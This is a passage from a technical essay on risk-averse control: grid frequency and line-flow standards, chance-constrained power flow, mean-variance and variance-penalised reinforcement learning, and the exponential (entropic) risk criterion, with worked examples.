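- It ignored the frequency, so an operator could be forced to correct an error that was helping the grid.
- An area could make up for five very bad minutes in one direction with five equally bad minutes in the other.
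- It left the ACE entirely unbounded for 10% of each month, about three days, and an area could miss the limit by 1 megawatt or by 1,000 without any difference to its result.

The last fault is common to every rule that counts breaches without measuring them.

The replacement is the Balancing Authority ACE Limit, or BAAL, which becomes tighter as the frequency gets worse:

limit on ACE = 10·|B| × (3ε)² / |ΔF|.

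An Eastern area with a bias of 1,000 megawatts per 0.1 hertz may oversupply by up to 1,620 megawatts when the frequency is 18 mHz too high, but by only 540 at 54 mHz and 324 at 90 mHz. The limit applies only to errors that push the frequency further off. An area at the limit scores −700% on CPS1 for that minute, so the two rules use the same scale, with CPS1 covering the average and the limit covering long excursions.

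NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* standard (BAL-001-2) requires an area to score at least 100% on CPS1 over each twelve-month period and not to exceed its BAAL for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the standard in April 2015, and NERC's 2021 guide includes the same two rules.

The newer limit, the BAAL, also has gaps. The count of minutes over the limit restarts after one minute within it, so an area could exceed the limit for 30 minutes, recover for one and exceed it again. The count also restarts if more than half of the frequency readings in a minute are missing. The BAAL doesn't cap the size of the error during the 30 minutes either. Other safeguards, such as generators that automatically raise their output when frequency falls, have to deal with a sudden large loss of supply.

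Frequency became steadier at the times of day when it used to swing most, when demand changed quickly and large blocks of scheduled trades began or ended. NERC attributes the improvement to both the BAAL and new tools that identified which areas were responsible for the swings. Those swings also violated an assumption behind CPS1, that the areas' errors are mostly unrelated. If ten areas each have an error with a standard deviation of 50 megawatts, their total error has a standard deviation of 158 megawatts when the errors are independent and 500 when they are perfectly correlated. If the areas all adopted the same forecasting model, the standard deviation of their total error would move towards 500 megawatts.

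### Limits on power lines

The whole grid shares one frequency, but each power line has its own current limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and after some minutes it may touch a tree or trip. Grid operators therefore run a calculation called optimal power flow, typically every 15 minutes to an hour. It finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand and keep every line within its limit. The standard version treats the wind forecast as certain.

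Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012), in *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, replaced each fixed line limit with a chance constraint, which requires the probability that the flow f exceeds the limit f_max to be at most p. Wang and Chapman classify an average cost combined with such a constraint as a risk-averse objective.

The method has three steps. Suppose the wind farms together produce Ω megawatts more than forecast. Each ordinary generator i then lowers its output by a share α_i of Ω, and the shares add up to one. In the usual linear approximation of a grid, the flow on each line is its average plus a weighted sum of the errors at the individual wind farms. If those errors are independent, the variance of the flow is

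Var[f] = Σ g_k²·σ_k²,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the error at farm k, and g_k is the change in the line's flow for each extra megawatt from that farm. The weights g_k depend on the shares α_i, because they include the response of the generators.

If the errors are also normal, the flow is normal too, and the chance constraint becomes

E[f] + η·σ_f ≤ f_max,

where η is 3.09 for a probability of 0.1%. This is the margin from the start of the section, with one important addition. The optimiser can change σ_f as well as the average, by choosing which generators respond to the wind. The resulting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optima in which a solver can get stuck, and a specialised algorithm solved it for grids with thousands of lines in seconds.

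The objective already penalises variance because generators usually have quadratic costs. The expected value of c·p_i² is c·(p̄_i² + α_i²·Var[Ω]), where p̄_i is the planned output. Minimising this spreads the balancing work over many generators. But it penalises variation in generator output and does not directly limit overloads on the lines, so the chance constraints are still necessary.

Bienstock and colleagues tested the method on a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 nodes, where 18 wind farms supplied 20% of the power. Under the standard calculation, two lines were overloaded half of the time and another a third of the time. With chance constraints, the largest probability of overload was 200 times smaller, and the cost rose by less than 1%. The increase was so small partly because the standard calculation had put the average flow on some lines at the limit, where even small errors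 cause an overload half of the time.

Chance constraints were also compared with a fixed buffer on a 39-node model of the New England grid. They allowed wind to supply 30% of the power. Under the standard calculation with a 10% buffer on every line, five lines were still overloaded at that level. Clearing the overloads meant cutting wind to 5%, which cost almost five times as much as the chance-constrained solution. The comparison assumes that wind power is free, so much of the difference is the price of the fuel that replaced it. Still, it shows that a single buffer for every line is too small for lines with variable flows and wasteful for the others.

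These results assume that wind errors are normally distributed. To see what happens when they aren't, the researchers planned the operation of a model of the Pacific Northwest grid for a maximum overload probability of 2.27%, a margin of two standard deviations, and then drew the wind errors from other distributions. The highest overload probability was 4.6%, from a very lopsided distribution. Cantelli's inequality would allow up to 20% for the same margin. The result was much lower because the error in a line's flow is a sum of errors from many wind farms, and sums of many independent errors tend towards a normal distribution.

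Forecast errors did more damage. When the average wind differed from its forecast by 25%, the highest overload probability rose to 15%, but it stayed below 6% when the standard deviation was off by 25%. A controller with the right risk tolerance but a biased forecast would therefore do worse than one with slightly wrong margins. The model also assumes that forecast errors at different wind farms are independent, which Bienstock and colleagues defend for farms more than 10 kilometres apart and periods of about 15 minutes. They acknowledge that it ignores large ramps in wind power. A storm front that shuts down several farms would cause such a ramp.

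Roald and colleagues tested the different margins on a standard 118-node model, using real forecast errors from the Austrian grid and allowing each limit a 10% chance of breach. Ignoring uncertainty led to breaches of some limits in 80% of cases. With normal margins, the limit breached most often was exceeded in just under 11% of cases, and the binding limits were breached in fewer than 10% of cases on average. That average was 3% with the single-peak margins and 0.25% with the Cantelli margins, which cost the most.

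Statistical tests rejected the normal distribution for most of the flows, yet margins calculated from a normal distribution matched the data best. This can happen because a margin that allows a 10% chance of a breach depends on the middle of the distribution, where a normal curve can fit well even if its tail is wrong. Similarly, the plotted version of Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, needs a smaller margin than the normal curve at 10% (1.08 standard deviations against 1.28) but a larger one at 0.1% (5.1 against 3.1).

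The Austrian test therefore supports normal margins for everyday operating limits, but provides little evidence about rare breaches. It used 2,207 observations, of which only about two would lie beyond a 0.1% limit. The calculation also took its means and variances from the test data, which no operator can do in advance. Roald and colleagues recommend normal margins where the accepted probability is a guideline, and single-peak margins where it is a strict limit.

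Chance constraints have two further weaknesses. They apply to each line separately, so if ten lines each have a 1% chance of overload, the chance that at least one overloads may be close to 10%. Like CPS2, they also count breaches without measuring their size. A line 1% over its limit counts the same as one 50% over, although the second will trip much sooner.

### Moving variance around a network

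Even when every line meets its chance constraint, some flows may swing widely. A line with plenty of spare capacity can have a large σ without breaking any rule. Bienstock and Shukla (2017), in *Variance-Aware Optimal Power Flow*, argue that such swings are undesirable in themselves, because they disturb voltages and transformers and make the grid harder to understand and control. They add a penalty to the expected cost of generation:

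expected cost + Σ ψ_l·Var[f_l],

where the sum runs over lines l and the weight ψ_l sets how much the variance on each line matters. This is a penalty on a physical quantity, not on the variance of the total cost.

A small example network shows how the penalty can mislead. A town is next to a wind farm whose output has standard deviation σ. One main line connects the town to a hub with a large, cheap generator that runs at constant output and many small generators that can respond to the wind. On the town's other side, a chain of 11 lines connects it to a more expensive generator that can also respond.

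The cheapest plan leaves all the balancing to the small generators at the hub. When the wind drops, they produce more and the extra power travels along the main line, so the flow on that line has a variance of σ². The small generators have their own lines to the hub, but each carries so little of the variation that the total variance over all lines is still about σ².

Suppose an operator wants to halve the variance on the main line. The hub's share of the balancing has to fall to √0.5, or 0.707, and the expensive generator takes the other 0.293. Its response has to pass through every line in the chain, so the variances, in multiples of σ², become

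main line: 0.707² = 0.5

each line in the chain: 0.293² = 0.086

all lines together: 0.5 + 11 × 0.086 = 1.44.

The main line is steadier, but the total variance has risen by 44%, and the plan costs more.

The result is worse if the lines in the chain are weak. Bienstock and Shukla next divide each variance by the square of the line's limit, which is a better measure of stress. They give the main line a limit of 9σ and each line in the chain a limit of 2σ. The total was 1/81, or 0.012, under the cheapest plan. After the change it is

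0.5/81 + 11 × 0.086/4 = 0.24,

about 20 times as high. With only four lines in the chain, it still rises more than sevenfold. Yet every line continues to meet its own safety constraint, with three standard deviations of margin, so a check of the limits alone would not reveal the deterioration.

Penalising all the lines together, instead of only one, would have prevented this. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so when the wind varies, other generators have to vary their output too, and that power has to travel along some lines. If the operator ignores cost and minimises the plain sum of the variances, the expensive generator should take only one-twelfth of the balancing, which lowers the sum by about 8%. If the operator first divides each variance by the square of the line's limit, the generator's best share is less than half a percent.

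Bienstock and Shukla designed the small network to be extreme, and their test on the Polish grid was much less dramatic. They added 22 variable sources that supplied about 18.5% of demand. Solving the penalised problem directly failed for numerical reasons, so they started from a plan that met the safety constraints and corrected it in two rounds. In each round, they rerouted the average flows to create slack on the lines, chose new balancing shares that lowered the variance, and then moved towards those shares as far as the limits allowed.

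The penalty covered the 100 lines with the largest flows and any others close to their limits. Their total variance fell by 26% after one round and 29% after two, while the expected cost stayed about the same. The set of lines changed slightly between rounds, so the totals are not exactly comparable. Lines outside the 100 largest had much smaller standard deviations, around 15 megawatts, so the procedure had not simply moved the variation to minor lines. Because the penalty applied to the sum of the variances, it did not limit the variance of any single line, and the line with the third-largest flow still had the largest standard deviation in the grid, about 91 megawatts.

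## Penalising the variance of the total cost

A grid can keep its frequency and flows steady and still cost far more in some years than in others. The mean-variance objective, E[C] + λ·Var[C], penalises this variation in the total cost C.

*The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) describes the efficient frontier in Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory. This is the set of portfolios whose expected return cannot rise without more variance and whose variance cannot fall without a lower return. An investor chooses a point on this frontier by setting λ, the weight on variance.

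Markowitz's investor chooses only once, whereas a controller acts every day and can respond to what has happened so far. Most of the difficulties in this section come from that difference. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The reservoir fits this model if each day's inflow is independent of earlier inflows. In 1982 Matthew Sobel published a formula for the variance of the total cost under a fixed policy in such a process. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that he did not give an algorithm for finding the best policy.

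### Why the variance does not split into days

The expected cost of a season splits neatly into days. Let c be today's cost, x today's state and x′ tomorrow's. If V(x) is the expected cost from today to the end of the season, then

V(x) = c + E[V(x′)].

This is the Bellman equation, which a program can solve by starting on the last day, finding the lowest-cost action in each state, and working backwards one day at a time.

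Sobel's approach was to do something similar for the square of the cost. Write the remaining cost as c + C′, where C′ is everything from tomorrow on. Its square is c² + 2cC′ + C′², so the expected square U(x) satisfies

U(x) = c² + 2c·E[V(x′)] + E[U(x′)].

*Risk-averse Decision-making & Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives the version with a discount factor γ, which makes each day count a little less than the day before. This version multiplies the middle term by γ and the last by γ². With or without discounting, a program can compute V and U together and obtain the variance as U − V².

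That is enough to evaluate a policy, but not to choose one. Substituting both equations into U − V² gives the variance from today on:

Var(x) = E[Var(x′)] + Var[V(x′)].

The last term causes the difficulty because it measures how much tomorrow's expected costs differ between the states that might occur, and so depends on what the policy would do in all of them.

Choosing the lowest-variance option in every state can produce a policy with a higher variance overall. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be wet or dry. Under Policy P, the remaining cost is 10 if it is wet and 0 if it is dry. Under Policy Q, it is 4 or 6 with equal chance, whatever the weather. Once the weather is known, P has a variance of 0 and Q a variance of 1, so a program that worked backwards and kept the lowest-variance option in every state would choose P. Before the weather is known, however, P has a variance of 25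 and Q a variance of 1. For this reason, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh conclude that the variance does not suit policy iteration, the classic method of improving a policy state by state.

### Spending more after a good day

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) uses a two-day example to show that the best action can depend on money already spent. Stated as costs, the example gives the controller the option to stop at once for a fixed cost of 2. If it continues, the first day costs 0 or 1 with equal chance, and on the second day the controller chooses whether to pay 0 or 1.

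Suppose the designer requires zero variance. A policy that sees only the current state acts the same way on the second day whatever the first day cost, so its total cost varies unless it stops at once, at a cost of 2. A policy that remembers the first day's cost can keep the total at 1 by incurring a cost of 1 on the second day if the first day cost 0, and a cost of 0 if the first day cost 1.

Half of the time, this makes the controller incur an unnecessary cost of 1. If it always chose a cost of 0 on the second day, the total cost would average 0.5 and never exceed 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that mean-variance optimisation can lead a controller to incur losses deliberately like this after a run of unexpectedly good results.

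The objective that selects this plan can also reject it halfway through. With λ = 4, the plan that always totals 1 scores 1, while always paying 0 on the second day scores 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the plan with the deliberate loss is better on the first morning. If the first day turns out to be free, its cost is now fixed, so neither remaining choice has any variance, and paying 0 scores better than paying 1. A controller that applies the same objective again on the second morning therefore drops the plan.

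Model predictive control re-plans at every step, so it would abandon a plan that deliberately adds cost to bring a low total up to the expected one. This avoids the waste, but the variance the designer calculated at the start is then wrong, because the controller never carries out the plan it was calculated for. To hold the controller to the plan, the designer can fix the total expected at the start as a target, penalise squared distance from it, and have the controller track the cost so far. A trained policy that observes only the state of the equipment can't follow such a plan, because the plan also depends on the cost so far.

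Piribauer and colleagues proved that when a system accumulates savings until it reaches an end state, the best policy under a variance penalty needs to track those savings only up to a certain bound. Beyond that bound, it saves as little as possible for the rest of the run. An operator who saw a cooling plant do this after a mild spring would probably assume it was faulty.

### How hard the exact problem is

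Mannor and Tsitsiklis also showed that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof turns the puzzle of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums into a control problem. With probability one half, a run ends immediately with a total of zero. Otherwise it passes through n steps, and at step i the controller either adds r_i to the total or subtracts it. The total has zero variance only if the additions and subtractions cancel exactly, so the controller has to solve the puzzle to achieve it. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8 but can be extremely slow for hundreds of large numbers.

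If the policy can keep track of its accumulated cost, there are algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers involved, so rounding costs to the nearest €1,000 speeds them up. For simpler policies that use only the date and the current state, the problem stays hard even with small numbers.

The variance formula helps to explain this. Suppose an operator tosses a coin at the start of the season to choose between two policies. The overall variance is the average of the two policies' variances, plus an extra amount if their means differ. Mixing two policies therefore never improves a mean-variance score, and the search has to jump between separate solutions because no smooth path connects them. Mixing can help when there is a hard cap on the variance instead. In another example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, one action changes nothing and the other saves 1 on average with a variance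 of 1. If the cap is one half, a controller that cannot randomise can never use the second action, but one that uses it at random a quarter of the time stays under the cap and saves 0.25 on average.

For runs without a fixed end date, Piribauer and colleagues showed that deciding whether any policy reaches a given score takes exponential time in the worst case. They also showed that finding the policy with the least variance among those with the best expected cost takes only polynomial time, and that this policy needs no memory. A designer who uses variance only to break ties therefore avoids most of the difficulty. For totals over a fixed period, which arise in inventory management and many other tasks, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the lack of an efficient approach as an open gap.

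### An algorithm that learns the mean and the variance together

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error rather than solving for the exact optimum. In *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, Tamar and Mannor (2013) do this with two learned parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates what will follow from each action.

The method rests on a formula for how a small change in the policy affects the objective. For day t, let S_t be the cost paid so far, J_t the expected remaining cost after that day's action, M_t the expected square of the remaining cost, and J_0 the expected cost of a whole season. The formula assigns the action a weight of

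J_t + λ·[M_t + 2(S_t − J_0)·J_t].

Adding λ·(S_t − J_0)² completes the square. That amount is the same for every action available on the day, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the weight becomes

J_t + λ·E[(season's final total − J_0)²].

In other words, the actor judges an action by the remaining cost it leads to, plus a penalty for ending the season far from the usual total. The algorithm repeats four steps:

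1. Run a full season in the simulator with the policy held fixed, and record the states, actions and costs.
2. For each day, add up the cost that actually remained, and move the critic's estimates J_t and M_t a little towards that sum and its square. Move J_0 towards the season's total.
3. Compute the weight of each day's action.
4. Change the policy so that actions with a high weight become less likely and those with a low weight more likely. These changes must be much smaller than the critic's, so that the critic can keep up.

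In large systems the critic can only approximate J_t and M_t, which introduces bias. Tamar and Mannor remove this bias by having the critic use features of states and actions that match the policy. They also fit the remaining cost a second time, giving extra weight to days when the cost so far was already high. Under these and some technical conditions, the policy settles at a point where no small change improves the objective, though it may be much worse than the best policy. The update printed with the algorithm reverses two signs and leaves out S_t, so implementations should start from the gradient formula they prove.

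A few invented numbers show what the weights do. A season normally costs 100, λ is 0.1, and this season has cost only 30 so far. One release plan would bring the remaining cost to exactly 40 and another to exactly 60, for totals of 70 and 90. The weights are

40 + 0.1 × 30² = 130 and 60 + 0.1 × 10² = 70.

The update therefore makes the more expensive plan more likely. If the policy's inputs don't include the amount spent so far, the algorithm averages such updates over good and bad seasons, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

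### Tests from 2021

Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, estimate the variance directly. Each day, their critic computes δ, the difference between its previous estimate of the total cost and its new estimate given the day's cost and the next state and action. The variance from today on is the expected value of δ² plus the discounted variance from tomorrow on, so the critic can update its variance estimate every day without waiting for the season to end.

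Their actor then penalises each action for the variance that follows it. This omits part of the action's effect on the variance, because an action can also change the gap between good and bad branches, as Policies P and Q did. The published proof sets the missing part to zero by replacing an average over next states with each individual next state, which is not valid in general. The method may still be useful, but it does not exactly follow its stated objective. The omission even has an advantage, since in the two-day example this actor would not incur a cost of 1 just because the first day had cost nothing.

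The first test was a small maze with a patch of frozen squares. Ordinary squares added nothing to the total cost, while frozen squares added or subtracted a random amount that averaged zero. A risk-neutral objective therefore gave no reason to avoid the patch. The policy trained with the variance penalty learned to go around it, with similar average results and much less variance over 100 training runs. This was an easy test because the safer route added almost nothing to the average cost, so the penalty mainly decided between routes that were otherwise about equal.

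Simulated walking robots were a harder test. The table compares the penalised method with PPO, a standard risk-neutral algorithm. Cost here is the negative of the robot's score, and the standard deviations are square roots of the reported average variances.

| Robot | Cut in variance | Cut in σ | Rise in average cost | Change in average cost plus σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93% | 300 | 184 | −116 |
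| Hopper | 39% | 180 | 320 | +140 |
| Walker2d | 24% | 141 | 433 | +292 |

The average score fell by 12% to 16%. HalfCheetah's scores also became much less spread out. For the other two robots, the average fell by more than the standard deviation did, so even a fairly unlucky run, one standard deviation below average, probably scored worse than before. Jain and colleagues' own implementation of Tamar and Mannor's method halved the variance for HalfCheetah but made almost no difference for the other two.

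### Penalising variation from day to day

An easier objective penalises the variance of the daily cost instead of the season's total. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call this quantity reward volatility. Let c_t be the cost on day t and m its discounted average over all days and runs. The volatility is

ν² = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γ^t·(c_t − m)²].

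Apart from m, this is a sum over days, so it has an ordinary Bellman equation. It also limits the variance of the discounted total:

Var[C] ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)².

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The total differs from its mean by Σ γ^t·(c_t − m). The square of this sum is at most Σ γ^t·(c_t − m)² times Σ γ^t, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The expected value of Σ γ^t·(c_t − m)² is ν²/(1 − γ), so the variance of the total is at most ν²/(1 − γ)².

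Low volatility therefore guarantees low variance of the total, but the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, it is 10,000·ν². If daily costs were independent and had the same mean, the true variance would be about 50·ν², roughly 200 times smaller. The bound is exact only when every day in a run costs the same and the runs differ from each other, which could happen in a drought year or when a controller has a persistent fault.

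Volatility can also be high when the variance of the total is zero. Bisi and colleagues describe a system without randomness in which one route alternates between small gains and losses and another between gains and losses ten times larger. Both routes give the same total every time, so its variance is zero, but the second route has 100 times the volatility of the first. A bank that checks its position every evening has good reason to care about this difference, but a water company may not. If a pump costs either 10 a day to run, or nothing for nine days and 100 for planned maintenance on the tenth, the total is the same and predictable. Without discounting, the volatility is 0 for the first schedule and 900 for the second. Penalising volatility would push a controller to avoid planned maintenance, which could make the plant less safe.

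Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple way to optimise this objective. The difficulty is that m depends on the policy, so the penalty changes whenever the policy does. They use the fact that a variance is the smallest possible average squared distance from any fixed number y, and alternate between two steps:

1. Set y to the average daily cost of the current policy.
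2. Hold y fixed and train a new policy to minimise the average of c + λ·(c − y)².

The second step is a risk-neutral problem with a modified cost, so any standard learning algorithm can solve it. If both steps are solved exactly, the score never gets worse from one round to the next.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods on eight simulated robot tasks with random noise added to every action. Methods that penalised the variance of the total learned almost nothing, with one exception, even after extensive tuning. One likely reason is that their updates contain the square of a whole run's total, which is extremely noisy. The day-by-day method did learn. For Hopper, it cut the variance of the total by 71% compared with the risk-neutral algorithm it was built on, and lowered the average score by only 3%. For Walker2d and Ant, it cut the variance by 88% and 96%, but the average score fell by more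 than half.

Zhang and colleagues judged the methods by average score minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1. By this measure, their method beat the risk-neutral algorithm on six of the eight tasks. However, the average has almost no effect on the measure. On Ant, the measure improved by 96% and the variance fell by the same percentage, although the robot's average performance fell by 53%.

### A method from September 2026

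Researchers are trying to remove the second critic. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a statistic computed from the ordinary critic's estimates. One version tracks how much each estimate has moved around its running average during training. The other trains ten copies of the critic, each on a random half of the data, and measures how much their estimates differ. The policy then avoids actions for which this statistic is large.

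Penalising the spread of an estimate takes less computation than penalising the variance of the total cost, but the two quantities are different. An estimate can keep changing because results are random, because the program has seen little data, or because the policy is still changing. The proof that training converges only requires the penalty to stay below a fixed limit, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the result may differ from that of penalising the true variance.

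On a 12-by-12 grid with a patch of random costs, like the frozen squares in the maze, the tracking version cut the variance of the total cost by 83% and left the average about the same. A more realistic test used 970 minutes of sensor data from a factory that makes superconducting wire. The researchers trained a model to predict the wire's critical current, the most it can carry without loss, and used the model as a simulator. The controller adjusted the heater's current and voltage. They made the simulated noise grow near the heater's limits and after sudden changes.

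The standard deviation of the total fell by 63%, from 6.78 to 2.52, and the standard deviation of the critical current late in each run fell by 74%. The average critical current dropped by 6%. These gains may be partly luck. Both versions have a risk-neutral baseline with the penalty switched off, and the two baselines should behave alike, but the standard deviations of their totals were 6.78 and 4.48. Measured against the second baseline, the standard deviation of the total fell by 44%. Nobody has yet tried the controller on the production line.

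### When a lower cost counts against a policy

All of these methods take it for granted that less variance is better. The main objection to the mean-variance objective is that this can be plainly false. Suppose Policy C always costs 100, while Policy D costs 100 or 60 with equal chance. D is never worse and half of the time it is much cheaper. With λ = 0.1, the scores are

Policy C: 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 100

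Policy D: 80 + 0.1 × 20² = 120.

The designer rejects D because it sometimes saves money. A measure breaks one of the coherence axioms described in a later section if it can prefer an option that is never better than the alternative.

The exact point at which this starts is easy to find. If an outcome has probability p and cost c, raising c slightly changes the objective at a rate of

p·[1 + 2λ·(c − E[C])].

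When an outcome's cost c is more than 1/(2λ) below the average, a designer can improve the score by making that outcome more expensive, for example by burning money. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 5 below the average, and D's good outcome is 20 below the average. The same effect causes the deliberate losses after a good day.

The wire-making test may contain a real example of this. Panda and colleagues chose the policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.01 as the best. The policy trained with a weight of 1 had a higher standard deviation (4.16 against 2.52), and they described that weight as counterproductive. But its average result was better, both over all runs and over the worst tenth, so much of its extra spread must have come from good runs. The differences were small, and its critical current varied more late in the run, so a factory that needs uniform wire might still prefer the 0.01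 policy, though someone who cares only about the total would not.

### Other measures of spread

Replacing the variance with the semivariance, which penalises only results that are worse than average, does not solve the problem. The semivariance averages the squared excess above the mean and counts lower costs as zero. For Policy D it is 0.5 × 20² = 200, half the variance. With λ = 0.1, D then scores exactly 100 and ties with C, and with any larger λ it scores worse than C. The good outcome lowers D's average to 80, so the semivariance penalises the ordinary outcome of 100 as an overrun.

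Penalising the square root of the semivariance works better. The resulting objective, mean-semideviation, is coherent when the weight on the semideviation is between 0 and 1, and Bisi and colleagues list it among the coherent risk measures.

In 2023, Luo and colleagues proposed another alternative for reinforcement learning, the Gini deviation, which is half the expected absolute difference between the costs of two independent runs. For Policy D, two runs differ by 40 half of the time, so the Gini deviation is 10. With a weight of 1, the mean plus the Gini deviation equals the expected cost of the worse of two independent runs, so raising the cost of an outcome can never lower the sum. The Gini deviation also has the same unit as the cost, so it doubles when all costs double, while the variance quadruples.

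The table shows how large the weight on each measure must be before a designer rejects D. The last column is for a version of D in which the saving of 40 occurs only 1% of the time.

| Measure of spread | Saving half of the time | Saving 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | above 0.05 | above 0.025 |
| Standard deviation | above 1 | above 0.10 |
| Semivariance | above 0.1 | above 2.5 |
| Semideviation | above 1.41 | above 1.005 |
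| Gini deviation | above 2 | above 1.01 |
| Squared excess over a fixed limit of 100 | never | never |

The weights on the variance and the semivariance depend on the unit of cost, so only the rows for the standard deviation, semideviation and Gini deviation are directly comparable. The standard deviation does worst of these, because with a rare saving, even a weight of 0.11 is enough to reject a policy that never costs more than its rival. The last row avoids the problem because the limit does not change when the policy gets cheaper. Someone has to choose the limit in advance, but this may not be difficult for a utility with an approved budget.

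### Small weights and harmful surpluses

A defender of the variance penalty can answer that λ = 0.1 is too large for costs of this size, since D wins when λ is below 0.05. The objective never rewards waste as long as no outcome is more than 1/(2λ) below the average cost, and a designer can check this in simulation. Systems with rare disasters usually meet this condition easily, because the disasters cost far more than the average while ordinary days cost only slightly less. In the choice between pumping policies A and B, for instance, λ could be about 200 times the value at which B wins, and still no outcome would fall below the limit.

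This is a good defence for a policy that someone has already trained and examined. It is weaker during training, when the algorithm tries many policies whose distributions nobody knows in advance. The scale of λ is also easy to get wrong. Under the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, λ = 1 puts the limit at half a point better than average, in tasks where scores can run into the thousands. The safest small weight is the tie-breaker, which chooses the steadiest policy among those with the best average. It never chooses C over D, but it also can't accept a worse average in exchange for protection.

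Another defence of penalising variance is that unusually good results sometimes cause harm. Piribauer and colleagues mention energy grids, where surplus energy is hard to store. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process that deposits material on components. The manufacturer wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the components to be alike, so an unusually thick layer is a problem.

Both examples are convincing, but in each a physical quantity varies, either the energy supplied or the thickness of a layer. Penalising the variance of that quantity directly, as engineers do for frequency and flow, expresses the concern better than penalising the variance of C. If surplus energy is expensive to get rid of, the cost function should include that expense, so that a day with a large surplus no longer counts as cheap.

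## Exponential penalties and their link to robust control

A variance penalty can reject a policy for saving money, and its best plan depends on what the controller has already spent. The exponential criterion avoids both problems:

R_θ(C) = (1/θ)·log E[exp(θC)].

The entropic risk measure multiplies each possible cost by a parameter θ and takes the exponential, which makes high costs count far more than low ones. It then averages the results, takes the logarithm, and divides by θ to get back to units of cost. A larger θ means more aversion to risk. As θ approaches zero, the score approaches the expected cost, and as θ grows, it approaches the worst possible cost.

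Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied the exponential utility criterion to Markov decision processes in 1972, and David Jacobson applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs in 1973. In *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021), Smith and Chapman call it the standard approach to risk-averse control.

### Variance as a first approximation

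Expanding the exponential and the logarithm as power series gives

R_θ(C) = E[C] + (θ/2)·Var[C] + (θ²/6)·E[(C − E[C])³] + …

The first two terms are the mean-variance objective with λ = θ/2. If C is normally distributed, the later terms are zero and the two objectives agree exactly. Otherwise, the third term measures skew, which is positive when the rare outcomes are the ones with high C.

Skew decides the choice between the pumping policies A (usually 100, but 10,100 one day in a thousand) and B (110 or 120). With θ = 0.0001, the first two terms give

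A: 110 + 0.00005 × 99,900 = 114.995

B: 115 + 0.00005 × 25 = 115.001,

so a designer who stops there picks A by a hair. The exact criterion gives A about 117.2, leaves B at 115.001, and picks B. The skew term adds 1.7 to A's score and the remaining terms add 0.5.

The criterion also puts a price on a rare loss, as the variance penalty did. If a loss L has a small probability p, and p·exp(θL) is small too, the score is close to

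ordinary cost + p·(exp(θL) − 1)/θ.

With θ = 0.0001, the exponential penalty counts a loss of 10,000 as about 17,200, while the variance penalty counts it as 15,000. For a loss of 50,000, the figures are 1.47 million and 175,000. Høj's complaint about steep limit lines also applies here, because few people who agreed to θ = 0.0001 would realise they had agreed to weight large losses so heavily.

Unlike the variance penalty, the exponential criterion never ranks a policy above one that costs less in every case. With λ = 0.1, the variance penalty ranked policy D, which costs either 100 or 60, below a policy that always costs 100. The exponential criterion with the matching θ of 0.2 ranks D first, with a score of 96.5 against 100.

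### Why it splits into steps

The exponential of a sum is a product. If c is today's cost and C′ is everything from tomorrow on, then

exp(θ(c + C′)) = exp(θc)·exp(θC′).

Money already spent therefore multiplies every remaining option's score by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking. In the two-day example, a controller with this objective pays nothing on the second day, whatever the first day cost. It also has no reason to abandon its original plan when it re-plans.

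Let V(x) now be the lowest achievable score from state x to the end of the season. Stanford's *EE365*, a set of lecture slides on risk-averse control, gives the recursion as

V(x) = min over u of { c(x,u) + (1/θ)·log E[exp(θV(x′))] }.

This is the Bellman equation with the expectation replaced by R_θ, so a program can still work backwards one day at a time. The split is exact only without discounting, but many learning algorithms use discounting.

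An example from the slides shows what the recursion does. A buyer must buy an item in one of four periods, and each period's price is the square root of a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 10. In the last period the buyer has to accept any price. Working backwards gives the highest price worth accepting in each earlier period:

| Period | Risk-neutral | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
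| 2 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.45 |

The risk-averse buyer settles sooner. The average price rises from 1.67 to 1.71, and the chance of paying one of the four highest prices falls from 9.8% to 4.8%.

The recursion saves a lot of computing time. Smith and Chapman optimised a pump between two stormwater tanks to limit sewer overflows in a four-hour storm. The optimisation took 10 minutes with the exponential criterion. With conditional value at risk, it took 136 hours on the same number of processor cores, because that program also had to track the accumulated cost.

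### The worst model, at a price

The criterion has a second meaning that matters more for safety. Let P be the designer's probability model and Q any altered model. Their relative entropy, D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)], is zero when they agree and grows as Q moves away from P. Then

R_θ(C) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − (1/θ)·D(Q‖P) }.

A designer who minimises the exponential criterion therefore prepares for the worst case, over all altered models, of the expected cost minus a penalty for how far the model differs from the original. A larger θ reduces this penalty, so the designer prepares for larger errors in the model.

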